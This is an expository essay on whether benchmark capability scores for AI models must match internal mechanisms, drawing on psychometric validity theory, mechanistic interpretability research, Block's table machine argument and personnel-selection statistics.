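# Whether AI capability scores must correspond to internal mechanisms

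## Capability scores, constructs and mechanisms

Evaluators compute a capability score from an AI model's answers to test items and treat it as a measure of how much of some capability, such as reasoning or arithmetic, the model has. Researchers and developers use these scores to rank large language models (systems that learn from text to produce more text). Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s about when a test score measures the trait it is named after. AI researchers have recently taken up the same dispute, with the new option of examining the test-taker's internal mechanisms. The mechanisms they find often don't match the capability named on the test, and people disagree about whether that counts against the score.

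An invented example shows the difficulty. Two models take the same addition test, 200 sums of two three-digit numbers, and each gets 180 right, a score of 90%. Model A adds column by column. Given 347 + 285, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and continues leftwards to get 632. Its only flaw is that it drops a carry when carries run through three columns in a row, as in 678 + 345. Model B instead uses many partial rules and gives the answer that most of them favour. For 347 + 285, one rule puts the sum near 630, another makes the answer end in 2 because the two numbers end in 7 and 5, and others store particular pairs. Model B goes wrong when its rough estimate falls midway between two numbers with the right last digit.

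The shared 90% measures the same thing in both models if it is read as the share of three-digit sums they get right, but as a measure of whether they use the carrying procedure, it is roughly right about A and false of B. "Ability to add" falls between these two readings, and whether B has it depends on how the term is defined. The two models may also fail on different items. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026), which develops a way to compare models by their predictions, starts from the fact that equal accuracy does not reveal whether two models err on the same inputs. Real language models can also produce the same behaviour through different internal implementations, as *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found when it compared several model families with around a billion parameters each. It concludes that asking for "the circuit" behind a capability is a malformed question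 for models of that size.

### From answers to a score

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a capability score as an average error over a set of items, with a rule that assigns each answer a numerical error. If the item is to continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, the answer 21 gets an error of 0 and any other answer gets 1. For a broad capability like reasoning, the evaluator takes a weighted average over several such tests.

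Every step involves a choice, though. If the instructions ask for digits alone and the model answers "The total is 632", a strict rule marks the answer wrong and a lenient one marks it right. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 items about Indian financial regulation and scored the answers twice, once with a strict, format-dependent rule and once with a second language model as judge. The two rules ranked the models differently, and neither uniformly favoured the same models. The strict score depends on both knowing the answer and presenting it in the format the scoring software expects. The judge also made errors, and in a hand check of 28 items from a pilot, all of them gave credit for sound intermediate work that ended in a wrong answer.

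A score also depends on which questions the test includes. Any test samples from a much larger set of possible questions, and a 90% score on a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, even if the sampling is random, which it often isn't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

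### From a score to a capability

People want to use scores to make claims about a construct, which is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which one can read a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. A benchmark is a published set of test items with a scoring rule. Bean and colleagues describe it as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", their word for the construct. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths questions, but they are less comfortable when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which is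 the step at issue here.

A criterion is an outcome, separate from the test, that a score is meant to predict. Freiesleben imagines someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score; the criterion is how well the model fills them in. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts the criterion. A score can have high predictive validity even if its name is wrong. If a shop needs to add up three-digit invoices, the 90% may predict performance equally well for A and B.

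Some researchers define capabilities without reference to a model's internals. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. By that definition, both A and B can add. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) requires more than a high score. It tested models on tasks in constructed languages, which proved hard for models that had done well on established benchmarks. The paper suggests that the benchmarks may be at fault, because many do not establish that success *requires* the capability in question. It considers the objection that its own tasks simply test a different ability, but rejects it because, in its view, abstraction over meaning is a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. That reply depends on how reasoning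 is defined. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that the field had not examined what it means to say that a model is able to do something, and the disagreement over the constructed languages supports their complaint.

Psychologists have a formal way to connect scores with something unobserved. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model, which researchers infer from the pattern of observed scores. The simplest version is the one-factor model:

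x_i = λ_i θ + ε_i

Here x_i is a test-taker's score on test i minus the average score of all test-takers. Each test-taker has a single value of the latent variable θ across all the tests. The loading λ_i is the number of points the score on test i rises when θ rises by one unit. The remainder, ε_i, includes everything else that affects the score, such as odd items, formatting problems and luck.

Now let θ have a variance of 1, and assume that the remainders are uncorrelated with θ and with each other. The covariance between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, λ_i λ_j. If addition has a loading of 0.8 and subtraction 0.7, and both scores also have a variance of 1, their correlation should be 0.56. Researchers use the observed correlations among at least three tests to solve for the loadings (one correlation is not enough to determine two loadings), and then estimate θ for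 each test-taker.

A good fit means that the correlations look as they would if one quantity underlay performance on all the tests, but it does not establish what that quantity is. Calling θ "arithmetic ability" identifies a term in an equation with a construct, which needs a separate argument. The same is true when the tests range very widely and θ becomes what psychologists call a general factor.

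Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the equations make consistent sense only if θ is something real. They also argue that, in models of differences between people, θ can cause those differences without the causal relation holding inside any one person. If the same holds for AI, models A and B could have exactly the same θ in a one-factor model that fits perfectly and still add by different means, because the equation describes how test-takers differ and not the procedure each one uses.

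### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability studies the procedures that neural networks use to compute their outputs. In this field, a mechanism is a set of parts of a model that interact to produce a behaviour. A mechanism is discrete if researchers can distinguish it from the rest of the model and it does one describable job. Model A's mechanism for carrying would be an example.

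Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of identifying a network's mechanisms into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is difficult because single neurons, the smallest computing units, tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

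The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a model's activity using a large dictionary of entries, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these entries "latents", but they are unrelated to θ.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes circuits as chains of operations that detect some features and turn them into others. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It represents the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a part of that graph sufficient to produce a given behaviour.

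A component that becomes active whenever a model adds may not contribute to the addition. Testing whether it does requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes or removes the component and observes how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the common variants: setting a component's activity to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with the same component's activity on a different input.

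Their worked example applies the swap to a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly labels one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They save the activity of one module in the network's first block during the vacuum-cleaner run and insert it into the rain run. The network's internal score for "vacuum cleaner" rises from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changes from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap also works at the corresponding module in the second or third block. These early modules therefore carry information that decides the answer, but the swap doesn't show how they compute it.

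In model A, disabling whatever holds the carry should make 347 + 285 come out as 522, the column sums without their carries. No single removal would have that effect in model B, where deleting a rule would cause errors on scattered problems. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) applies the same idea to benchmarks, disabling particular abilities inside a model and rerunning the tests to see whether they measure the abilities they are supposed to.

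Freiesleben points out that the mechanisms found so far mostly concern narrow behaviours, such as handling the location of Paris or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. A benchmark score for "reasoning" covers a much broader range of behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the field still needs a clearer theory of how low-level circuits combine into reasoning or planning.

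### When the expected part does not turn up

"There is no reasoning module in there" can report any of three quite different results, and arguments about capability scores often slide between them.

When researchers search for a mechanism and find none, the result depends partly on their tool. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often than not, no small set of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary captures the concept a user cares about. They don't know why, but they offer several possible explanations. The model may not divide up the world that way, the dictionary may be too small, or the autoencoder may have been trained on the wrong data. For example, autoencoders trained on general text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chat-formatted text had them, so the model did represent the concept.

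In other cases researchers do find a mechanism, but it is wrong or at least differs from the one the test's name suggested. Image classifiers have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on addition in which the numbers wrap round, as on a clock face, used a Fourier method, based on waves, instead of carrying. Such findings show how a model produces its answers, and they cast doubt on the label given to the capability. The fish case looks like a failure of validity, because the score would fall sharply on pictures of fish without anglers. The addition network's method is unusual but still adds correctly, so it undermines validity only if the construct was "adds as people do".

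The remaining possibility is that the computation runs through the whole model. Something still produces the answers, so a mechanism exists, but it isn't a discrete one. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models may represent a single thing across several attention heads (components that move information between words) and even across layers.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two largely separate sub-networks that do the same task in GPT-2, a small and old language model. The task is to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, as in "Ruth and Omar sat down, and Omar passed the salt to". After finding the first sub-network, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sub-networks contained 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair.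 Each scored 100% with all connections outside it switched off.

The removal test is troubling because its result, taken alone, would look like proof that Chen and colleagues had found the only mechanism. When they deleted the first sub-network and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet nearly all of the second sub-network was still there. They infer that behaviour emerges from a dense set of competing, partly redundant mechanisms. That is a reasonable reading, but their experiment directly shows only that many small parts would each suffice, which is a weaker claim than that the task needs the whole model. The experiment also covers just one task on one small model, though an appendix covers others.

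### What benchmark authors report

The best count of how often benchmark builders deal with any of this is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

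Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined the construct they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned a construct whose meaning is contested. (The appendix instead shows a slight majority, with 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, so the figure supports only "about half".) Only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Of all the articles, 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of the literature a reader cannot tell whether a four-point gap between models could be due to chance.

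In an appendix tally relevant to models A and B, evaluators could compute the score from the model's outputs alone in 422 cases, while 32 required some access to the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Even that access falls far short of examining mechanisms. Bean and colleagues write that for many constructs the process behind an answer matters as much as its correctness, but their checklist for benchmark designers doesn't include inspecting the model's internals. They recommend better definitions, better sampling, checks for leaked test items and analysis of errors.

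The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are very influential in practice. Still, only very large errors would overturn the main finding that nearly half of the authors gave no reason to think their score measured what it was named after.

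### Four views of validity

Measurement theorists disagree about what would count as a good reason. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. The difficulty with this seemingly plain definition is what "measure" means.

On the causal view, which Borsboom defends, the addition score is valid only if an ability to add really exists in the models and differences in that ability cause the differences in their scores. On the predictive view, the score is valid to the degree that it predicts a criterion, regardless of what happens inside the models. On the network view, which comes from psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, "ability to add" gets its meaning from its stated relations to other constructs and to observable results, and the score is valid if it fits those relations.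 On the argument view, which Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed in educational testing, validity applies to each claim based on the score, so "B can total these invoices" and "B knows how to carry" need different evidence.

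## The view that a capability must exist and cause the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the standard version of the causal view. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and warmer air makes the mercury rise.

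The definition doesn't say how to find out whether a capability exists and causes the score. Thermometers were valid before physicists understood heat, and an addition test could be valid today even if no study supported it. Borsboom and colleagues criticize validity theory for focusing on knowledge, meaning and correlation rather than on what exists and what causes what.

### Why correlation is not enough

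A test can correlate perfectly with something it doesn't measure. Taller adults tend to be heavier, so readings on a bathroom scale correlate with height. Even in a group where that correlation was perfect, the scale would still measure weight, because putting on a heavy rucksack changes the reading and standing on tiptoe doesn't. Cases like this support a remark that Freiesleben quotes from the 2004 article: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." The same worry applies to AI. If larger models do better at nearly everything, addition scores will correlate with French vocabulary scores, so a strong correlation between two arithmetic tests is weak evidence that either one measures arithmetic.

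A statistical model that fits the data well doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, from 2003, Borsboom and colleagues recall a demonstration in which people toss coins and a researcher records each toss as if it were an answer to a test item. The results agree perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for right-or-wrong items, although no skill lies behind them. (Independent tosses are what that model predicts for people who all have the same ability.)

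Correlations also cannot show whether test-takers differ in degree or in kind. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a statistical model with five continuous personality factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as one with six types of people. By the same result, a researcher could not tell from correlations alone whether AI models have more or less of a single arithmetic ability, or whether some add column by column, like model A, and the rest combine partial rules, like model B.

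Their positive argument for realism starts from the possibility of error. Someone who ranks one test-taker above another on intelligence can be mistaken, and much of the statistical theory concerns how likely such mistakes are. But nobody can be wrong about a test-taker's position on θ unless the test-taker has a true position. They allow that constructivists, who regard θ as a human invention, might make sense of estimation another way, but they leave it to constructivists to work out how.

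The attribute also can't be the score itself. Psychologists usually assume that dominant people agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant, so the trait comes before the answers. Socioeconomic status works the other way, because a rise in salary raises a person's status. An average over several benchmarks is like socioeconomic status in that evaluators compute it from the answers, so it can't have caused them. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about personality research, where investigators had treated summary scores as causes. A "reasoning index" that averages five tests therefore can't be the attribute, and a defender of the causal view has to propose something else that explains the five scores.

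I think most readers will agree that the bathroom scale example shows that correlating with an attribute is not enough to measure it. The example doesn't show that correlations are useless as evidence, or that everyone who uses a score needs a measurement, since a tailor who had only the scale could still make a decent guess at trouser length from a customer's weight.

### Block's table machine

The strongest argument for examining internal mechanisms comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block criticizes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. He first revises the test to remove the judge, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style and are also easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines,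 picked out words like "father" and returned stock questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block's revised version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

He then describes a machine that meets the definition. Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that the set-up fixes the length of the conversation in advance and relies on the number of grammatical sentences being finite. The programmers write down every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. At each turn, the machine looks up a stored conversation that matches the present one so far and types the next line. Its replies would be sensible whatever the other person typed, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence at all. This supports the doctrine he calls "psychologism",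 which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

Nobody could build the machine, because even if each remark could be any of only 1,000 sentences, there would be 10³⁰ possible openings of ten remarks. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about what "intelligent" means, but it makes the machine a poor analogy for a language model in open conversation. A table is practical for a narrow test, such as adding two three-digit numbers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a model C could store the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs and score 100%.

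Block uses "intelligence" for something like the possession of thought or reason, and "capacity" for what a system would do given certain inputs and internal states. He grants that the table machine has the capacity to converse sensibly but denies that it is intelligent. Model C likewise has the capacity to give the sum of any two three-digit numbers, and its score is accurate if taken to mean only that. If "ability to add" is meant to cover four-digit numbers, C lacks it, but an evaluator can discover that by asking for 1,204 + 3,377. Block's argument is needed only where no further question would reveal the difference. It therefore supports looking inside the model when the construct includes how an answer is produced, as "reasoning" arguably does, but gives little reason to do so when the construct concerns results.

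Block also denies that intelligence requires human machinery. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do but whose psychology is as different as if other engineers had designed it. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His argument therefore rules out some mechanisms but doesn't require a particular one. Most real models resemble neither the Martians nor the table machine. Model B's partial rules, for instance, do more than look up answers but don't amount to a general procedure, and the table machine example doesn't show how to classify such cases.

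### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

AI researchers tend to have more practical reasons for looking inside models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with two models that behave identically, one through sound computation and the other through brittle shortcuts. They argue that explaining a model's mechanism can be a way to evaluate the model, provided the explanation's claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

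The claim that some component of model A holds the carry during addition is falsifiable if a definite result would refute it, such as the model still answering 632 to 347 + 285 with that component disabled. It is reproducible if researchers find the same component when they repeat the search or vary the inputs. To be predictive, it must also let researchers predict what the model will do in untested conditions, such as which new sums it will get wrong.

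Lee and colleagues use an example from translation to show why all this is necessary. An English sentence about a doctor who lost a stethoscope doesn't give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a masculine or feminine form, and the model writes "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron determines the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to the profession, in which case the model has a bias, or to explicit signs that the person is male, in which case it may not. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, and only sentences unlike that data can show which is right, so a neuron's label needs the same kind of validation as a test's name.

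Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of finding a shortcut in a test and assuming that models take it. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for this task let models guess well from only one of the two sentences, but Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger which found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on such shortcuts.

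How close are current methods to the standard? Lee and colleagues rate four families of them, and none meets all three criteria:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks (models that must decide by way of concepts labelled by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (which words a model weights most heavily) | No | No | No |
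| Probing (training a small classifier to read information out of a model's activity) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These twelve ratings are a position paper's judgements rather than experimental results, and five of them are "maybe". Still, they come from people who want interpretability to succeed at this job.

Lee and colleagues' case for examining a model's internals differs from Block's. The brittle model would eventually answer differently from the sound one, so the mechanism matters mainly as an early warning about behaviour. Someone who cares only about prediction could accept that, though whether internals give better warnings than scores is an empirical question. The paper makes one exception. If a regulation forbids the use of a protected characteristic in a decision, the process matters even when each individual output looks acceptable. Lee and colleagues also don't adopt the causal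 view, because they treat benchmarks as informative and don't make a score's validity depend on finding a mechanism.

### Differences between test-takers and processes within one

Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 against reading "the attribute causes the score" as a claim that some part of a model produces its answers. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, remembers how addition works, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence isn't one of these steps, but it helps explain a difference between two people, namely why Einstein scores higher than John.

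With height, the two kinds of explanation coincide. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, and so would replacing him with a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way. John and Peter may be equally intelligent and fail the same item for different reasons, John because he forgets the patterns and Peter because he can't rotate shapes in his head. Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which the latent structure varied from person to person, with one factor for some, two for others, and so on. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the group's data excellently.

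Part of this problem is easier to solve with language models. Suppose that test-takers at a given ability level (θ) have a 0.70 chance of getting an item right. That could mean that each of them would succeed on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of them always succeed and the rest always fail. Psychologists can't tell which, since they would have to repeat the question and wipe the person's memory each time. A language model without stored memory starts every new session from the same state, so an evaluator can ask it the same question a hundred times, leaving some randomness in how it picks its words. Doing this with several models that have the same estimated θ will show whether the 0.70 describes each model or only the group.

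The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can cause something only if it does so within each subject. In a comment published the same year, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The objection has some force, because a gap between A's score and B's score can only come from what happens in A and what happens in B. The 2003 article had already conceded this by describing the latent variable as parasitic on individual processes that "realise" it. It is still disputed whether the *same* thing must produce the score in every test-taker.

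If a trait never changes within a person, it can't explain any change in that person's answers. Borsboom and colleagues call such a construct "locally irrelevant". Arousal may be different, because a person's arousal may vary over time along the same dimension on which people differ from each other, which would make it "locally homogeneous". A released model with fixed weights is about as stable as a test-taker can be, but its developers can test saved copies from different stages of training. They can then see whether its scores on several tests rise together in the same pattern that separates one finished model from another. If they don't, this model developed along a different dimension from the one that ranks finished models.

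### Whether the view needs a discrete mechanism

Philosophers call a property multiply realised when different underlying arrangements can each give rise to it. If the ability to add is multiply realised, models A and B can have the same amount of it even if their underlying arrangements differ. The causal view then requires models to differ in some real respect that produces the differences in their scores, but it doesn't require a discrete mechanism.

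Finding a discrete mechanism wouldn't be sufficient either. Suppose every model on a leaderboard had the same circuit for carrying digits, and it worked equally well in all of them. The circuit would help explain why the models can add, but not why one scores 90% and another 75%. The gap might come from how well they follow formatting instructions, in which case the addition test would be measuring that skill.

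This freedom can make the causal claim uninformative, as the 2003 article acknowledges. If θ is shorthand for whatever process leads to a test-taker's answers, then "θ caused the score" is trivially true of any test. A defender of the view therefore needs to limit what counts as the same attribute in different models.

One source of constraints is *Mind the gap* (2011), in which Rogier Kievit and colleagues turned theories about the relation of mind to brain into measurement models that data can contradict. On identity theory, a psychological attribute simply is an attribute of the brain, so test scores and brain measurements are two sets of readings of one latent variable. Supervenience theory is looser. It rules out a psychological difference without a physical one, but allows different physical states to underlie the same psychological state. In the corresponding model, the physical measurements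 jointly determine the latent variable, which then affects the scores:

θ = γ₁m₁ + γ₂m₂ + … + γ_k m_k + ζ

x_i = λ_i θ + ε_i

Here each m_j would be a measurement of an internal part of an AI model, γ_j is the weight of that part, and ζ covers whatever the measurements miss. The second line is the one-factor model. If there are two parts, each with a weight of 0.5, then ignoring ζ, a model whose parts measure 2 and 0 has the same θ as one whose parts measure 0 and 2, so the equations permit multiple realisation.

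Substituting the first line into the second shows that one more unit of m_j raises the expected score on test i by λ_i γ_j. If addition has a loading of 0.8 and subtraction 0.7, then any internal difference that adds 8 points on addition must add 7 on subtraction, whichever part it is in. A part that raised the addition score but not the subtraction score would be evidence against a single θ for both. Researchers could therefore test the causal view across a population of models without locating an "arithmetic module". To test it by editing one model, they would also have to assume that changes within that model affect scores in the same way as differences between models.

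*Mind the gap* applied its models to personality scores, intelligence tests and neurological measurements. According to a summary by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, Kievit's thesis concluded that supervenience agreed best with both theory and data. The summary also includes a warning about Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds across a group reverses within its members. For example, stronger models might write longer workings than weaker ones, while each model writes its longest workings on the items it gets wrong. The conclusion about supervenience concerns brains and can't be assumed to hold for language models. Human brains share an anatomy, whereas two language models may have different numbers of layers and no obvious correspondence between their parts. The approach looks most practical for models that share a design.

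### Whether the view asks too much of language models

Freiesleben thinks no one can currently show what the causal view requires. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He holds that claims that an attribute exists need particularly strong evidence, and that those who make them must provide it. He considers and rejects three replies.

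Defenders might appeal to mechanistic interpretability and hold that capabilities exist as identifiable parts of the model. Freiesleben answers that the findings are fragmentary, and that he would need to see robust mappings between internal structures and the behaviour associated with complex capabilities. That is a fair comment on the evidence, but the causal view doesn't have to claim that capabilities are identifiable parts. Under multiple realisation, a capability could be real without any such part recurring from model to model. The burden of proof is still on the defenders, as Freiesleben holds. If they give up the search for a part, they still need other evidence, such as the proportional pattern across tests, and the sources for their view provide it only for people, if at all.

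They might instead accept that if models have no such attributes, benchmarks don't measure capabilities. Freiesleben calls this overly restrictive, because capability language is justified by helping people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. His answer seems to me too quick. A defender can agree that the scores are useful and still deny that they are measurements, just as the bathroom scale is useful to the tailor. Evaluators could keep publishing the percentage of sums a model gets right and drop the claim about an ability behind it. It also wouldn't follow that only humans have capabilities. Freiesleben himself notes that the status of psychological constructs is controversial even for people, and Borsboom and colleagues found it slightly embarrassing that psychology couldn't say how constructs like intelligence relate to individual minds.

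The last reply weakens the view by identifying a capability with the corresponding behaviour. Freiesleben objects that behaviours generally don't cause one another. A model's success on reasoning tasks may correlate with its success at working out what other people believe, but doesn't cause it. He argues that without causes, a causal diagram of constructs shows only statistical dependence, and the position becomes the network view he prefers. This objection succeeds because defenders who define the capability as the behaviour have given up what was supposed to explain the score.

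He doesn't discuss an option between hidden parts and mere behaviour. Block reports the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that brittleness is not a cause of breaking, only the fact of breaking easily. But a wine glass breaks easily because of how its atoms bond, and a dry biscuit because of the air pockets in its crumb. If "brittle" means having *some* structure that makes a thing break easily, then brittleness helps to explain the breakage, even though glass and biscuit have little else in common. A capability could likewise consist in having some mechanism that produces the score. The defender would still need a reason, other than the shared score of 90%, to count A's carrying and B's partial rules as one attribute.

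## The view that prediction justifies a score

On the predictive view, a score can be justified without a reason to count A's carrying and B's partial rules as one attribute. The shop with the three-digit invoices can rely on the addition test if, in past records, models with higher scores got more totals right. The decision the shop bases on the score turns out well or badly depending on the totals, so learning how a model adds would matter only if it changed the forecast.

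### Summaries and hypotheses

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) separated two kinds of psychological term. An intervening variable only summarises observations, and researchers define and calculate it entirely from things they have measured. To use a hypothetical construct is to claim that something exists or happens which nobody has directly observed. Their examples from physics are resistance and the electron. A wire's resistance is defined by how much current a given voltage will produce, so a wire of 3 ohms carries half an ampere at 1.5 volts. Physicists take the electron to be a thing, and they mean more by the word than any list of meter readings.

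A statement about an intervening variable is true if the laws it summarises are true, but a statement about a hypothetical construct can be false even if all its predictions are correct. For example, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Physicists can derive that law from the hypothesis that gases consist of tiny colliding particles, but they can't derive the hypothesis from the law. MacCorquodale and Meehl call the hypothesis's extra content "surplus meaning".

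An average of five benchmark scores is an intervening variable. Anyone who accepts the five scores must accept the average, so by MacCorquodale and Meehl's rule it can be judged only on convenience. They point out that neurology could not refute the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who worked almost entirely with intervening variables, because he had made no claims about inner events. Likewise, if an evaluator reports only an average for model B, nothing interpretability research finds inside the model could refute it.

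Intervening variables can still have empirical content. One can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it moves a needle, and the agreement between the two methods is a fact about the world. Similarly, if an addition test in digits and another in words rank forty models in the same order, their agreement is an empirical finding.

An intervening variable can't explain anything beyond the laws it summarises. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of libido, which psychoanalysts could introduce as a harmless general name for sexual needs. Later in the theory, libido flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, which would require pipes that the nervous system doesn't have. An evaluator makes the same mistake by defining "reasoning" as an average over five benchmarks and, a few pages later, explaining a model's success on a new problem by "its reasoning ability".

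MacCorquodale and Meehl wanted psychology to keep hypothetical constructs, but thought these should be true, or at least compatible with what is known about the nervous system. People who hold the predictive view can accept the distinction and decline to make the riskier kind of claim.

### What happened with hiring tests

Employers have relied on something like the predictive view for about a century. They use tests of general mental ability to choose employees, although psychologists still can't say how intelligence relates to the processes in individual minds, as Borsboom and colleagues admitted in 2003. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research on hiring methods. They hold that predictive validity matters more to a hiring method's practical value than any other property.

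They estimated the validity of general ability tests at .51. This is the correlation between test scores and later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure comes from a database of 515 jobs and more than 32,000 employees, and applies to jobs of medium complexity. The estimate was .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for completely unskilled ones.

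Their formula for what a test is worth shows why they care so much about this number:

gain per hire per year = r × SD_y × Z

Here r is the test's validity, SD_y is the standard deviation of the dollar value of employees' output, and Z is how many standard deviations the average score of those hired is above the average for all applicants. The formula has no term for what the test measures. Schmidt and Hunter estimate SD_y as at least 40% of salary, or at least $16,000 for a $40,000 job. If SD_y is $16,000 and Z is 1, using a test with a validity of .51 is worth $8,160 a year per employee, compared with hiring at random.

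Schmidt and Hunter also cared about theory, though. They argue that general ability has a stronger theoretical foundation than any other hiring measure, and that psychologists understand what intelligence means much better than they understand what an interview measures.

To see where the .51 came from, one needs the formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by random errors of measurement:

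r_xy = r_true × √(r_xx × r_yy)

The observed correlation between the test and the criterion is r_xy, and r_true is what that correlation would be if neither contained random error. The reliabilities r_xx (for the test) and r_yy (for the criterion) are the shares of the variation in each that don't come from random error. Suppose r_true is 0.5, the test's reliability is 0.8, and the criterion is supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.6. Then the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.35.

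An employer needs a number in between, because it has to use the real test, errors included, but cares about how well people work, not about errors in supervisors' ratings. Removing only the criterion's errors gives 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45. Researchers who start from an observed correlation make this correction by dividing it by √r_yy.

In the studies behind the .51, the average observed correlation was .28. Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of .60, and dividing .28 by √.60 gives .36. He then corrected for range restriction, which raised the correlation to .51. People who already have a job have usually been through some selection, so their test scores may vary less than those of applicants, and a narrower range lowers the correlation.

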